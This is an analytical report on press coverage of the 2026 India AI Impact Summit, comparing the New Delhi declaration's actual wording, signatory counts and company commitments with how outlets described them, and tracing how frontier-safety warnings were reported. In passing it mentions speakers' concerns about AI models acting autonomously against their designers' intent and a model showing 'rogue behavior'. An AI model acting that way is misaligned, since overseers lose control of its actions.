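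He described the sum as less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true for a company with revenue above $300 billion. The sum is also small compared with the need. According to Swaika, India has approved more than $1.25 billion for its national AI programme, so the fund for the whole developing world would be a little over twice that amount. It would also equal just over one percent of the $250 billion in infrastructure pledges that Vaishnaw announced as the summit ended.

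Guterres also announced that the UN had appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts, and said that a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every country, would meet in Geneva in July. He hoped it would advance "common safety measures". He wanted human oversight of AI and protection for children, and he wanted shared evidence to replace "hype and fear". So the speech combined access with safety, although the harms he named were exploitation, manipulation and abuse.

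The Algerian channel's *Guterres Calls for $3 Billion Global AI Fund for Developing Countries* (AL24 News) kept to the wording of Guterres's speech. In India, The Tribune's *AI future can't be dictated by a few countries or billionaires* (2026) changed the emphasis slightly, reporting that he had called for governance "led by the Global South". The UN's text of the speech contains no such call. He praised India for holding the first AI summit in the Global South, and otherwise spoke of developing countries and of a voice for all.

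### What writers meant by "Global South"

The Tribune's addition fits a wider pattern. Indian officials and many Indian reporters used "Global South" to mean a group of countries that had common needs and that India could lead. Outsiders often used the term differently or chose another one.

| Commentators | Use of the term |
| --- | --- |
| Swaika | Partners with shared needs, for whom India has a credible model |
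| The Hans India | An outdated slogan that holds India back |
| Nalwoga | A promise of equal partnership that India should keep |
| Derechos Digitales | An alliance of academics and campaigners from several continents |
| AI Now Institute | A label that hides competing interests |
| Hickok and colleagues | Mostly replaced by "Global Majority", since over 80 percent of people live there |

European and American writers were more likely to treat talk of the Global South as part of India's foreign policy. *Going Big on Applied AI* (German Marshall Fund, 2026), from a transatlantic think tank, puts "Global South" in quotation marks. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from the American research group DFRLab, accepts that the summit highlighted Global South leadership but says the UN dialogue will show whether the principles become enforceable standards. Karthik Nachiappan's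 *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* (2026), from Singapore, presents inclusion and India's supply-chain partnerships as parts of one strategy. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections and Recommendations* avoids the question of which countries belong to the Global South by calling New Delhi the first summit in the series outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that includes South Korea, an earlier host.

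African news coverage was often friendlier to the summit than African think tanks were. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay wrote that the summit would place the Global South "at the heart of" AI governance and saw an opportunity for Nigeria. ITWeb Africa's *Global South wins hearts at India AI Impact Summit* reported on delegates from Ghana and Uganda who wanted partnerships. Phasha admired India's progress too, but ended by doubting whether Africa could catch up within a generation.

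Some of the apparent foreign praise repeated what Indian officials had said themselves. India's high commissioner to Nigeria told a Nigerian news agency that the summit would reshape the global debate on AI. The Free Press Journal's *AI Impact Summit 2026 To Reshape Global AI Discourse* (2026) then presented this to Indian readers as the finding of "a new report", though it named the envoy. New Kerala's *India AI Summit 2026* (2026) cited Phasha's article as evidence of how "the foreign media" saw the event, including the line that it was the world's biggest AI summit. Phasha had attributed that line to unnamed media outlets, and Modi had also used it.

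Latin America is harder to assess. Derechos Digitales and the Brazilian group Data Privacy Brasil are both advocacy groups, not news outlets. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) is a set of slides for an open meeting on 6 February, where campaigners planned to share information and explicitly not to write an open letter. The searches behind this comparison did not cover newspapers in Spanish or Portuguese, so their absence here is no evidence that they ignored the summit.

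## The declaration compared with reports about it

The words "Global South", "inclusive", "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the declaration that governments endorsed in New Delhi. The official copy from India's Ministry of External Affairs has a preamble, seven short sections that follow the summit's working groups, a conclusion and a list of endorsers. Both admirers and critics credited the declaration with things it does not contain, so people who knew it only from the news could easily have thought it stronger than it is.

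### What governments endorsed

In the passage on computing power and data, governments "recognize the importance" of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get, and "take note of" a voluntary charter on the subject. They promise no money, chips or deadline, so a government could endorse the passage and do nothing without breaking a promise.

The other development sections follow the same pattern. Governments welcome the spread of successful AI applications, including open-source ones "where appropriate", and take note of a platform for copying them from one region to another. In United Nations usage, to "take note" implies neither approval nor disapproval. Governments also want more training for workers and officials, fewer barriers between scientists and computing power, and AI systems that use less energy. The declaration uses "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. Its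 firmest wording is in the last paragraph, where governments "remain committed" to their "shared aspirations".

The section on "Secure and Trusted AI" is three sentences long. In the first, governments describe secure, trustworthy and robust AI as a foundation for trust and economic benefits. In the second, they note that it remains important to better understand "potential security aspects", and recognise the value of voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. The third is about the Trusted AI Commons, the shared collection of tests and tools.

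The governments do not name any risks in the declaration. "Security in AI systems" most naturally means protecting those systems from attackers, though the phrase is vague enough that a government could read it to include biological weapons or loss of control. Many of the same governments had explicitly warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley.

### A text finished before the summit

Reporters expected the declaration on Friday 20 February. Vaishnaw then promised it for Saturday and predicted at least 70 signatories, according to Time. *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in Arab News, said the declaration had still not been released on Saturday afternoon. The government released the text that evening and said it had used the extra day to collect more signatures.

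The explanation is believable, because the wording had been ready for at least eleven days. Officials in Brussels sent EU member states a revised draft on 10 February. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the final version only in spelling, grammar, punctuation and a blank where the number of countries would go. The Council circulated the text again on 13 February under its procedure for non-binding instruments.

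The early draft also changes how to read Mark Brakel's complaint about the official outcome. The outcome was already written by the time people were discussing loss of control in the corridors, so governments would have had to reopen it to add anything.

Some of the wording had changed earlier. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an advisory firm's briefing, reports that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons". The draft of 10 February already has the new name. The briefing also reports that some provisions seemed to have been softened under external pressure, but does not say who applied it.

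The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration, and the list grew after its release:

- On 21 February it had 88 endorsers. Deccan Chronicle correctly explained that these were 86 countries and two international organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.
- On 24 February the total reached 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).
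- The foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries, of which 90 are countries.

Several publications miscounted the signatories. ThePrint (2026) wrote that 88 "countries" had endorsed the text, then named the two organisations among the signatories. A table by Singh and colleagues gives 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice. The Pioneer (2026) ran the headline *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, although the official statement it quotes gives 88.

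The list includes Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. It also includes all 27 EU members, who make up 30 percent of the countries. There are 12 African entries, one more than Lillian Nalwoga counted in her article for CIPESA, but Nigeria and South Africa are missing.

### What the companies promised

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced a separate document, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Thirteen developers signed it, according to Singh and colleagues. *The Big Picture* (2026), a briefing from another advisory firm, The Asia Group, lists signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and four Indian developers (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket).

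The companies made two voluntary promises. The first was to develop better measures of how AI is spreading through the economy, and to publish anonymous, aggregated findings by the next summit, in June 2027. A labour ministry might learn from such figures whether accountants in its country use AI to draft letters or to do whole audits. The second was to improve how they evaluate AI systems in different languages, cultures and local settings. The Asia Group expected companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which grew out of G7 work. The Asia Group did not mention any outside check on the figures.

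Neither promise is about severe risk. In Seoul, by contrast, 16 companies agreed to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks and reducing those risks. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, an American research group that tests AI models. Seven of those twelve are among the companies that The Asia Group lists as signatories in Delhi. The Delhi document did not replace the Seoul promises.

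The language promise could still help with severe risk indirectly. DGA Group interpreted it as extending safety testing to more languages, and a safeguard that works only in English is easy to get around. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) called the promise the first of its kind and credited years of research and advocacy, but noted that it was not binding.

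Indian reports described these commitments more accurately than the heading about safety in Nolan's Fortune article did. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) presented them as a matter of inclusion, as did Kumar (2026) in the Sunday Guardian, an Indian newspaper. Kumar correctly called them voluntary and wrote that they concerned usage data and multilingual evaluation.

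### Headlines and openings

Most Indian reports began with the number or importance of the endorsers. NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026) was the most enthusiastic. A story from the Indian agency PTI, published by ThePrint as *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026), names the United States, Britain and China in the headline. Many newspapers abroad used AFP's report, including the United Arab Emirates' Khaleej Times, which ran it as *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). MLex, an international subscription news service that covers regulation, published *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026).

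| Outlet | Emphasis of the headline | Opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NDTV | 88 nations back India's vision | "Sweeping global endorsement" of that vision |
| ThePrint (PTI) | American, British and Chinese endorsement | The leading endorsers, and a "significant milestone" |
| Deccan Chronicle | 88 countries endorse the text | International backing and investment |
| MLex | Rivals united behind an Indian-led framework | A "diplomatic victory" for India |
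| Nolan | The declaration and $200 billion | The summit as the centre of the global AI debate |
| Khaleej Times (AFP) | The call for secure AI | Criticism that the text was too generic |
| Daily Sabah (AFP) | The call for secure AI, without binding steps | Dozens of countries, including the United States and China |

The writers' sources explain these differences better than their nationality does. MLex is not Indian, but it worked from the government's statement, and its report read much like NDTV's. AFP had reporters in Delhi who telephoned or met critics. Newsrooms in Dubai, Istanbul and Karachi ran versions of the same AFP report, so their coverage does not show that they reached the same view independently.

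In an official release, the government called the declaration a "significant milestone in global cooperation" on AI. PTI attributed the claim to "an official release" and The Pioneer put it in quotation marks, but IANS printed it as its own description in its report on the 91 endorsers.

AFP revised its story during the day. Malay Mail (2026) published an early version that opened with what dozens of nations had called for and noted the lack of concrete commitments. By the evening, AFP had quotations from two experts and put the criticism in its first sentence. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called the text "another round of generic voluntary promises". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, said the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that governments should develop them into binding law.

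*Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026), the version in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, highlights the experts' criticism in a separate line. But the editors cut Russell's call for binding law, probably just to save space, and kept only his remark that it was good to have any commitments at all. The cut makes Russell, a campaigner, sound like a fairly satisfied observer.

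Russell may have been talking about the company promises rather than the declaration, or about both documents. Nolan quoted a nearly identical remark from him about the promises, and he told her he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. AFP linked his comments to "Saturday's commitments", although governments made almost no commitments that day.

Nolan quoted the widest range of outside sources. Besides Brakel and Russell, she quoted Mark Surman, president of the software organisation Mozilla, who saw "real hunger" for open and culturally adapted AI, and Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral. Mensch worried that a foreign supplier could switch off the AI on which a hospital or government depended. Her readers therefore got a discussion of power over AI. Deccan Chronicle cited Vaishnaw first, and many Indian readers first learned how many countries had agreed.

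### What reporters added to the text

Reports often made the declaration sound more specific than it is. PTI reported, from the official release, that the benefits of AI must be "equitably" shared. The official text has only "shared by humanity", which does not specify how large anyone's share should be. Nolan also wrote that the declaration called for equitable AI, and she listed among its aims ethical safeguards, transparency and a larger role for AI in health care, none of which is in the text.

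AFP made a similar mistake about safety risks. It described the declaration's tone as cautious on risks "from misinformation and surveillance to fears of the creation of devastating new pathogens". "Cautious" may have meant that governments said little, but readers would reasonably conclude that governments had discussed these risks in the declaration, when they had mentioned none of them.

AFP also shortened the sentence on policy. In the full text, governments want policies that enable innovation "while promoting the public interest", but AFP's quotation stops before those words. Although the clause is vague, it was relevant to a story whose main criticism was that the declaration did not protect the public.

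Specialist organizations also made mistakes. The Asia Group described the charter on AI resources as "committing nations" to expand access, although the charter is voluntary and most of the declaration's endorsers only took note of it. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and campaign groups, praised the declaration for emphasizing usage data and multilingual models, but those are the subjects of the company promises.

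Such errors were probably easy to make because the organisers had used words like "equitable" and "inclusive" all week, in speeches and in the release, and reporters would expect to find them in the declaration too. DGA Group checked the declaration and noted that "inclusivity" was missing, even though Modi had made it a central theme of his address.

### The American signature

On Friday 20 February, a day before the government published the declaration, Michael Kratsios told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. According to the White House text of his speech, he argued that governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He preferred rules for particular sectors and uses, and said the Trump administration was supporting a national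 framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property.

The next day the United States appeared on the list of endorsers, having refused to endorse the Paris statement a year earlier. Outlets dealt with this apparent contradiction in different ways:

- AFP's first report, in SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), came out before the declaration. It presented Kratsios's remarks alongside those of António Guterres, who had spoken that morning.
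- In its later story, which Khaleej Times printed, AFP placed the rejection and the endorsement close together, joined by "but". It offered an explanation only through Kak, who thought American support showed that the AI industry approved of the agenda.
- IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) combined the rejection with Kratsios's advice that countries build their own AI on American technology.
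- Brookings called the endorsement noteworthy because the administration had criticised and left several multilateral organisations. It pointed out that Kratsios had also accepted the need for both regulatory and other frameworks.

The declaration's wording removes most of the contradiction between the United States endorsing it and rejecting global governance, if "governance" means an international body with power. Governments promised to respect national sovereignty, favoured voluntary measures by industry and created no governing authority. The United States and India also signed a separate declaration on the Friday, promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

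The EU interpreted the same text in the opposite way. The European Commission's press release *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), published on the day of Kratsios's speech, listed "strengthening global AI governance" among the purposes of the endorsement. Both sides could be sincere because the text does not settle their disagreement. DGA Group reports, however, that the EU withheld support from some of the summit's other outputs because they duplicated UN work.

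### Was the breadth worth the weak wording?

Supporters of the declaration see its wide endorsement as its main achievement. The Asia Group argued that a non-binding text made it easier for very different countries to help shape norms. Singh and colleagues called it the widest agreement in the series by a significant margin, and took it as proof that a country in the Global South could set the terms of a major discussion on technology. Their collection also includes a count of references to "AI safety" in each summit's declaration, shown here with the endorsers.

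| Summit | Endorsers | References to "AI safety" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | 0 |

These figures seem to support the critics, who think governments reached agreement by giving up content, but Bletchley does not fit that explanation well. In 2023 the United States and China both endorsed its text, which refers to safety 15 times, so rivals can agree on strong language about danger when their governments want to. Seoul's short list also came from a small leaders' meeting, so it is weak evidence of how many countries would have accepted the wording.

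By 2025 both the American government and its objections had changed. DW reported that the Paris statement called for AI that was "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The Delhi text uses only two of those seven adjectives, "secure" and "trustworthy", to describe AI, although it also mentions open-source applications. India may have dropped the others to win American support, but DGA Group's report of unspecified external pressure is not enough to prove it.

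Britain's signature is harder to explain. The British government had rejected the Paris statement partly because the text did too little about AI's effects on national security, according to an essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues. It then endorsed a declaration that contains no concrete security measures and does not mention safety. Britain may have thought a vaguer declaration was harmless, or it may have wanted good relations with India.

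Kak's argument that American support reveals an industry agenda has some basis in the declaration's wording, especially the reference to "industry-led voluntary measures". But it does not explain why Cuba, Iran and China endorsed the same words. A simpler explanation for all four countries' support is that the declaration required nothing of them.

India succeeded diplomatically by getting the United States and Britain to endorse a summit text that China also accepted, which France had failed to do. One can infer much less about AI policy from that success. The declaration's wording was weak on development as well as safety. Nolan noted that governments had avoided the fact that a few economies and companies control the computing power, data and skills behind frontier models. The declaration also omits the fund that Guterres had proposed for poorer countries.

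### After February

More governments have joined some of the voluntary projects. The charter on AI resources had 22 signatories in an early count and 25 in a later one by Singh and colleagues, although the later count includes international organisations. The Trusted AI Commons had not opened to the public when DGA Group wrote about it in late February, and by June its working group was short of money.

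The Global AI Impact Commons, the collection of successful AI uses, is already online. One entry describes Adalat AI, a system for Indian courts that is now being tested in African countries. The entry lists the money, staff and technology the system needs, and gives a shared common law tradition as a reason it is easier to copy. Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh, in the Carnegie collection, warned that the site would go out of date without permanent funding and people to check new entries. They also wanted it to include projects that failed or harmed users, which would be at least as useful to a health ministry choosing a diagnostic tool.

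Most of the follow-up on safety consists of proposals. DFRLab wanted the UN's dialogue on AI governance to produce compatible safety frameworks and common benchmarks that national regulators could use. Tejas Bharadwaj, another contributor to the Carnegie collection, suggested that Switzerland use the next summit to discuss an international institution, like the physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, that would audit AI models independently. Developing countries could use its tests without paying for their own laboratory. But he thought the leading AI countries had little interest in a global watchdog.

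Some safety researchers were already looking to forums other than the summits. DGA Group expected much of the work on global AI governance to move to specialist groups such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which met in Paris the following week and is more open to Chinese participants. The United Arab Emirates will host the summit after Switzerland's.

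## Where frontier safety appeared in the coverage

Both Indian and foreign outlets mentioned frontier safety in their summit coverage. Governments named no severe risks in the declaration, so the warnings came from individual speakers, mainly three chief executives and two computer scientists. How much of each warning reached the public depended on which parts of a speech reporters covered, or whether they asked for an interview.

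### Altman's speech and three reports of it

Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke for about eight minutes on 19 February, in a session that Digital Watch Observatory's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) lists for 12.45 p.m. According to the captions of a Dailymotion recording, he said that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, but admitted that he could be wrong. He meant AI that could run a large company better than any executive and do better research than the best scientists.

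Altman warned that freely available biology models could help people create new pathogens, and that control of the technology by one company or country "could lead to ruin". He said nobody yet knew how to think about a superintelligence that served a dictator, or about countries using AI to fight new kinds of war. He mentioned the technical problem of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) only in passing.

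He proposed giving people wide access to AI, building defences across society, and releasing models step by step so that people have time to adjust. He also thought the world might need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Wide access and frequent releases are good for OpenAI's business, so he had a commercial interest in recommending them.

The table compares Sam Altman's speech with three reports of it: NDTV's *Sam Altman, At Delhi Summit, Shares One Thing He Agrees With Others* (2026), Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026), and an article in Outlook India. The Asharq Al-Awsat report relies on the news agency AFP.

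| Part of the speech | NDTV | Asharq Al-Awsat | Outlook India |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A body like the IAEA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruin if one company or country controls AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence within a few years | No | No | Yes |
| AI that helps people create pathogens | No | No | No |
| Superintelligent AI that serves dictators; new kinds of war | No | No | No |

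None of the three outlets mentioned pathogens, Altman's clearest example of a catastrophic risk, though all three reported the number of Indian users. He had discussed pathogens in only two sentences, and a call for regulation made an easier headline. Outlook India reported his line that "AI resilience is a core safety strategy", but without the example its readers could not tell what society was supposed to be resilient against.

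Outlook India reported in its headline that Altman had called for a "Global AI Regulator", which is firmer than his remark that the world "may need something like the IAEA". NDTV went further and described regulation as the summit's one consensus. A day later Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected global governance. Daily Sabah's *AI regulation 'urgently' needed, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) gave readers a reason to be cautious about Altman by reporting that he had warned a year earlier that overly tight rules could hold America back in the AI race.

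*Sam Altman Hails India's Sovereign AI Leadership at Delhi Summit* (2026), from another Indian site, NewKerala, took its headline from the opening compliments in his speech instead, but its summary included his forecast about superintelligence.

### Amodei and Hassabis

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had spoken for about five minutes that morning. According to the transcript in Digital Watch Observatory's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), he predicted that AI would surpass most people at most mental tasks within "a small number of years". He then named three risks in a single sentence: autonomous behaviour by AI models, misuse by individuals and governments, and economic displacement. To address these, he offered to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks. He was even keener on jointly studying AI's economic effects, and he spent much of the speech on Anthropic's Indian partners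 and new Bengaluru office.

Rediff's *Anthropic CEO Highlights India's Key Role in AI Governance* (2026) named India in the headline and listed the risks among its key points. Outlook Business' *India Is a Critical Testing Ground for AI, Says Anthropic CEO* used "testing" to mean trying out new products on a large market. In his speech, Anthropic's CEO wanted India's help in testing models for danger, though the magazine may have relied on other remarks he made that week.

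The most alarming version of the speech came from the OECD, which keeps a database of AI incidents and hazards based on news reports. *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities* (OECD, 2026) includes Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI causes catastrophic harm if not properly regulated. The transcript of his speech contains neither the word "existential" nor any probability. A press report may have added the figure from an earlier interview, and the OECD labels its summary as AI-generated. Anyone quoting the database would probably attribute a stronger warning to Amodei than he gave in Delhi.

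Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more specific about severe risk. On the summit stage, he warned about bad actors who turn useful technology into weapons and autonomous systems that do things their designers never intended. He wanted countries to agree on minimum standards. Telecomlive's *From India AI Summit stage, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis cautions everyone* focused on the two risks. Metro Vaartha's *AI to revolutionise science, medicine; societal challenges need global cooperation*, reporting on his talk of 18 February, opened with his "cautious optimism". Both descriptions are fair, since Hassabis expects great benefits and also fears misuse.

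Hassabis also told the BBC in Delhi that research on the threats of AI "needs to be done urgently" and that the industry wanted "smart regulation" for "the real risks". MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian site, republished the interview, in which the BBC contrasted his view with Kratsios's. The Turkish agency Anadolu summarised the interview from Istanbul, and the Malaysian newspaper Malay Mail printed that summary in its money section as *Google's AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026). His warning therefore reached readers on at least two other continents, but all of these reports came from the same BBC interview.

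### Russell's warning of extinction

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told AFP on Tuesday 17 February that technology companies were in an "arms race" that could wipe out humanity, and that governments should act together to stop it. He said that letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was "a total dereliction of duty".

AFP's article performs all four of Entman's framing functions. The problem is extinction, the cause is competition between companies, the moral judgement falls on governments, and the remedy is collective action. Courthouse News, an American legal news service, ran the article as *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. NDTV published it the same day as *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026). On Wednesday, Fortune (2026) published its own article built around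 the interview.

Indian readers could read a summit story mainly about catastrophic risk on one of the country's best-known news sites before Modi gave his address. But AFP reported the story, so it is not evidence that Indian newsrooms were pursuing the subject themselves.

NDTV heard from Russell directly on Wednesday, at its own AI conference. He said that nearly all the leading chief executives had admitted an enormous risk to humanity, and that one had told him privately that the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster, because governments would then regulate. NDTV put this at the end of its report on Altman and paraphrased it as Russell's own opinion that only such a disaster could move world leaders, but in the quotation below the paraphrase he is repeating the view of an unnamed executive. Russell himself asked governments to recognise the risks early, which assumes that they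 can act without a disaster. The anecdote is also hearsay, since nobody can ask the executive about it.

### Bengio and the safety report

Reporters covering the summit could consult the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on severe risks. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published it in early February, as part of a series that the countries at the Bletchley summit had commissioned. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, according to the report.

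Before the summit, Bengio warned in *Yoshua Bengio*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such attacks. He thought it was now up to policymakers to act. He did not expect treaties from New Delhi but hoped for informal coordination between governments. The report itself makes no specific policy recommendations, which protects its standing as a scientific review but may have made it harder to turn into news.

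Summit stories used the report in very different ways:

- MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* covered a session about it. Safety experts, Bengio among them, warned there that governments may be unprepared for machines that can act on their own. This was the most substantial use.
- Nolan, in her Fortune article about the summit's disorder, mentioned it only as the subject of an event that Bengio could not reach.
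- BOOM called it one of the most substantive documents on AI governance in circulation, and complained that Bengio "never made it to the main stage".

BOOM's complaint changed the story slightly. According to Nolan, Bengio was on his way to a side event at the Canadian Embassy, not to the main stage. BOOM mentioned that he spoke from the embassy right after the remark about the main stage, so readers might conclude that traffic had kept him out of the main programme. The government had not excluded him, as Nolan also mentioned that Bengio changed his route that evening so as not to miss a dinner with Modi.

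In her other article, about who controls AI, Nolan quoted Bengio at some length on dependence on foreign technology, which suited the subject. He said that a country with an untrustworthy partner should prepare a "Plan B", and that he did not want two powers to control the world. Neither Fortune piece explained why he chairs a report on safety.

In June, Balaraman Ravindran, the head of the summit's safety group, told Nidhi Singh that he disagreed with many things in the current edition of Bengio's report, but did not say which. Asked what everyone should read, he recommended the previous year's edition. He also named "existential risk" as one of the two most overused terms in AI safety.

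### Side events and safety institutes

AI Safety Connect, a group that arranges talks on international AI governance, held a closed-door briefing on the summit's second day. The organisers argued that safety work had to grow as fast as AI's capabilities. Two Indian trade publications, Voice&Data (2026) and CIOL (2026), covered the briefing. Both quoted a remark from the panel that people talk constantly about AI but pay less attention to AI safety, and the reports are so similar that they add little to each other. Voice&Data also contrasted the briefing with a week full of announcements about models and computing.

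Newswav's *"GenAI risks overtake safety systems," says tech experts* also reported on a gathering by the group. It drew more than 250 people from government, industry and universities, a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands of visits to the exhibition. Nicolas Miailhe, one of the group's founders, said there that safety measures were falling behind while companies invested trillions of dollars. Bengio also spoke.

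In its recommendations for the summit, the Future of Life Institute (2026) asked for wider participation in international work on biosecurity and loss of control, and looked forward to Indian leadership on standards that reflect different countries' needs. This suggests that safety groups did not necessarily want India to drop its theme. A reporter could have used the recommendations to write about development and catastrophic risk together.

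National AI safety and security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, were a small part of the week's speeches. Amodei said he wanted to cooperate with India in the tradition of their work. The Press Information Bureau had mentioned a planned Indian institute before the summit. In October, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) still called for one.

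### Four treatments of safety

The articles treated safety in roughly four ways, and only one of them put severe risk at the centre.

- As the main story. AFP's interview with Russell is the best example, because the danger of extinction is the reason for the article.
- As one leader's warning. Outlook India reported Altman's forecast and his call for an international body among his views on jobs, growth and India.
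- As background on earlier summits. The newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* described a "decisive shift from focusing on theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.
- As a narrower issue. CUTS International's *THE TALK* (2026), a daily bulletin from a policy group, reported on a session about deepfakes, automated scams and data breaches. BOOM wrote about a panel on child safety, and JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) covered Amnesty's objections to predictive policing and biometric surveillance.

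AFP's interview also relies on one person, Russell, so the difference between a main story and a leader's warning is how the reporter built the article. Extinction risk is the whole subject of AFP's interview, whereas Outlook India's article would still work without superintelligence. The BBC's interview with Hassabis is closer to AFP's, although Hassabis asked for research and regulation, while Russell wanted governments to slow AI development.

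Coverage that mentions safety only as background can be the most dismissive. A reader who sees "theoretical hazards" will probably assume that the earlier summits were about things that do not happen. By the 2026 summit, some of the hazards were no longer theoretical, as Bengio's remarks on hacking show. Some articles hardly covered safety at all. Computer Weekly's opening report, *India AI Impact Summit begins*, listed "safety and trust" as one of the seven focus areas.

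### Did development displace safety?

If editors had pushed safety aside to make room for development, we would expect reporters to replace speakers' warnings about severe risks with coverage of growth and inclusion. NewKerala's headline about sovereign AI and Outlook Business' article on Amodei fit that pattern. The omission of pathogens by NDTV and Asharq Al-Awsat fits it less well, because their articles were mostly about regulation, which is another part of the safety debate.

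Many articles covered both development and safety. The Core, an Indian business site, wrote that productivity gains dominated discussions "alongside safety concerns and uneven adoption". DW used the headline "Modi, Macron call for safety amid AI boom" and reported in its opening that Modi wanted both responsible governance and wider access. But "safety" in such articles could be vague. Modi had talked about deepfakes and children and only touched on loss of control, so articles about development mentioned safety in general more often than catastrophic risk.

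The remaining explanation is that governments had changed the agenda before reporters arrived. The AI Now Institute wrote before the summit that the original vision of a safety meeting had "diluted over time". Abhishek Singh, who runs the government's IndiaAI Mission and was one of the lead organisers, also said that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" in Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*, published the week before the opening. After the summit, Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) described how the organising frame had shifted from safety towards adoption and development.

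The settings in which the strongest warnings were made support this third explanation. Russell gave his in an interview with a news agency, and Hassabis made his most widely reprinted remarks in an interview with a broadcaster. Bengio spoke at sessions on his report and at side events. A reporter who covered only the government's announcements and the declaration would have heard very little about catastrophic risk. Altman and Amodei are partial exceptions because they raised severe risks from the official stage, so coverage of their warnings depended more on the choices of individual newsrooms.

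The changed agenda probably explains most of the absence of frontier safety from reports on official business, while editors chose which parts of speeches to include. These examples cannot show how much the balance of coverage had shifted since 2023, which would require comparing how the same outlets covered the Bletchley and New Delhi summits.

### The safety researchers' complaint and the replies

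Miailhe told Transformer before the summit that he was worried about "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". He said a good consultant would tell the organisers, who had seven working groups, to push one thing, or maybe two. He was more diplomatic at the AI Safety Connect briefing, when he was a guest in Delhi with an event to run. According to CIOL, he described the summit there as a turning point for India and the Global South.

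Transformer also objected to the timing, because a week earlier Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models. The newsletter accepted that the New Delhi summit would be slightly better than the Paris one, where in its view Macron had abandoned the focus on safety.

Abhishek Singh replied that the safety of frontier models was still "on the table". He acknowledged the risks and gave Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an example. He added that in the previous two years "the worst has not come true". That is weak evidence about the newer models, because the models of 2026 were much more capable than those of 2023. The warnings given at Bletchley could also be right without a catastrophe having happened by 2026.

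Lucia Velasco, who proposed a two-track summit before the Paris meeting, gave a better reason for keeping frontier safety out of such a large event. She asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country that builds no frontier AI systems. She said it would make no sense to talk to every government about a particular model that had shown signs of "rogue behavior" in a particular facility, and she wanted a smaller forum for that. If she is right, New Delhi was the wrong place for such talks, but the critics could still fairly ask where they should be held.

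Ravindran replied that safety had been there all along in another form. He told Singh in June that "trust is broader than safety", and that for him the subject includes people losing their jobs to AI. He counted the companies' promises on usage data and languages as part of the safety record, though he said two companies had declined to sign, which sidetracked the process. The summit did a fair amount for safety by his definition but very little by Bletchley's, and much of the quarrel between Indian officials and Western reporters is about which definition to use.

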